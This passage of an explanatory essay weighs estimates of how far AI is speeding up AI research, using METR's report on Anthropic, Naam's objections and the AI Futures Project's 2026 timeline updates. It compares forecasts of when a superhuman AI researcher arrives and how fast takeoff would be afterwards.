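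So METR's central estimate, taken at face value, suggests that Naam's figure is too low. The same boost would yield 0.1 or 0.2 only if each point made research 23% to 46% harder. Even with L at 1, this requires an r of only 0.3 to 0.7, around the low end of the published range.

But the calculation assumes that better AI caused the entire boost. If AI had sped up Anthropic only 1.2 times, as Naam estimated, the number would be about 0.1 at an L of 1. In his November reply, Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball describes a similar objection from critics who think spending on compute has grown even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

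Given METR's finding on training compute, the spending objection must be based on other inputs, such as compute for experiments and for running agents. Noahpinion reports that Garicano and Imas also found each unit of AI progress getting more expensive and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Ideas would be getting harder to find whether the feedback was above or below the threshold.

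Naam's claim of 5 to 10 times is therefore hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate, but it could still be right if the true value is near the bottom of METR's range or if AI's share of the acceleration is much smaller than METR thinks. His evidence about short tasks is easier to reconcile with that estimate, because AI can double the pace of research while still needing frequent help.

### Forecasts before and after November 5

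*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by members of the AI Futures Project, describes AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put that takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, their preliminary figure was 75%.

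Their timelines had also been getting shorter. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. One reason was that the length of task AI could complete on METR's benchmark seemed to be doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half.

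Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers. Their dates barely changed in that update, but less than three months later they changed a great deal because of METR's report.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

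The group used several methods, which make different assumptions about feedback.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Assumption about feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 | Automation brings no further speed-up |
| Extend employees' reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 | Automation brings no further speed-up |
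| Extend the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Automation brings no further speed-up |
| Extend the growth in AI's boost to research per index point | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more than the last |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Sometime in 2027 | A software explosion happens |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's figure | February 2027 | Automation keeps raising the pace |

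Three of the six methods give a date of 2027 or 2028 even if the feedback gets no stronger, so the forecast of an early date doesn't depend on a reproduction number above 1. It depends much more on whether the recent pace continues and whether current measures of research taste and automation reflect the abilities that a human researcher would still supply.

The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. If Anthropic caught up with its rivals during the period, extending its recent trend would give dates that are too early.

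The February 2027 result also assumes that the group's model is sound and that progress has been near the fast end of the model's forecasts. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November, and the result uses only the few runs that match that speed-up. A surprise this large is also evidence that the model is wrong or that METR's figure is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecasts became slower.

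Converting the surprise into researcher productivity makes its size clearer. In the spring, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* started from an estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive. It calculated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute. By the same relationship, making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would require researchers to be almost four times as productive. Employees using Mythos had reported a gain of about that size, but Todd and others had thought their figure far too high.

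Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, was more cautious than the AI Futures Project. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought people were right to move their forecasts earlier, and that many should have done so months before, but he worried that some were now going too far. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report.

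Paul Christiano also became more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very many people or overthrows the government. Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. But Mother Jones found that the consensus timeline, even among those most worried about these risks, was still a few years rather than a few months.

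Some forecasts from 2026 give later dates. In February, Thomas Kwa built a simplified version of the AI Futures model with eight parameters. According to METR, it predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The forecast predates the evidence from Anthropic, so it isn't a current alternative to the November dates, but it shows how much forecasts from the same basic approach can vary.

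### Disagreement about dates and about takeoff speed

Many of these forecasts concern when AI will take over research, while the estimates of r concern how fast progress would be afterwards. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about the date, and both expect a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to much more capable systems. Naam and Davidson disagree about the speed of progress after automation. Naam could accept autonomous AI research in 2028 and still expect its gains to fade, while Davidson's model describes what follows full automation without giving a date for it.

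Anthropic's Jack Clark estimates a 60% chance that AI will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. This would be strong recursion in Ball's sense, but the forecast doesn't cover how fast AI would improve. The article adds that a self-improving AI would probably face speed limits at first, partly because some jobs in AI development are harder to automate than others.

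Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts surveyed in 2025 said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. This shows broad agreement that the mechanism is possible but almost none of the disagreement about its strength, because someone who gave an explosion a 5% chance and someone who considered it nearly certain could both say yes.

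Researchers also disagree about what counts as a fast takeoff after the threshold. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the time for each trip around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord also describes a case between this and ordinary exponential growth, in which growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite. Someone could therefore accept a reproduction number well above 1 and still reject forecasts of superintelligence within weeks of full automation.

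The date of full automation and the speed of progress afterwards are partly linked. Strong feedback before full automation brings the date closer and suggests faster progress later, which is why METR's report changed both kinds of forecast. But a sudden advance in research taste could bring automation early without making later research easier. Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument, reported by Noahpinion. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI has recently become good at, where great persistence turns up many easy gains. If he is right, automation could come soon and bring a burst of progress, but the burst might end when those gains run out.

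### Parameters and observations

The return to research, r, accounts for much of the disagreement about takeoff speed. If we keep Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that each index point raises research productivity by 9%, changing r from 0.4 to 3.6 raises the reproduction number from about 0.2 to 2.1. That range covers most of the difference between Naam's view and a strong explosion. To narrow the range, researchers need to know how much compute companies have used to train their models since 2024. Otherwise, they can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. Measuring the same algorithms at several scales would show how much of the progress would remain if compute stopped growing.

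How long an acceleration could last on fixed chips depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies measure this by randomly assigning different amounts of labour and compute to research teams, using AI agents as the labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the two are needed in fixed proportions, doubling only one adds no output. If they are perfect substitutes and contribute equally, doubling either one raises output by 50%.

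The effect of better models on research productivity matters for forecasts of both takeoff speed and dates. An AI company could measure it with its own version of Yudkowsky's Intel test, giving similar teams equal computing power but models of different ages. Giving some teams several times as many agents would also help estimate L.

The company data that Naam relies on may be the most useful public evidence on timing. If the tasks OpenAI's models can finish unaided stay at around 16 minutes through the middle of 2027, the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher that year will probably be wrong. If they lengthen to several hours, Naam's main argument against near-term autonomy will be much weaker, though r could still be below 1.

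Anthropic may have sped up only because it was catching up. A company that starts behind can improve quickly by learning what its rivals already know, but this stops working once it reaches the frontier. Catching up will no longer be a good explanation if Anthropic keeps its new pace while leading, and OpenAI and Google speed up by a similar amount without a matching rise in spending.
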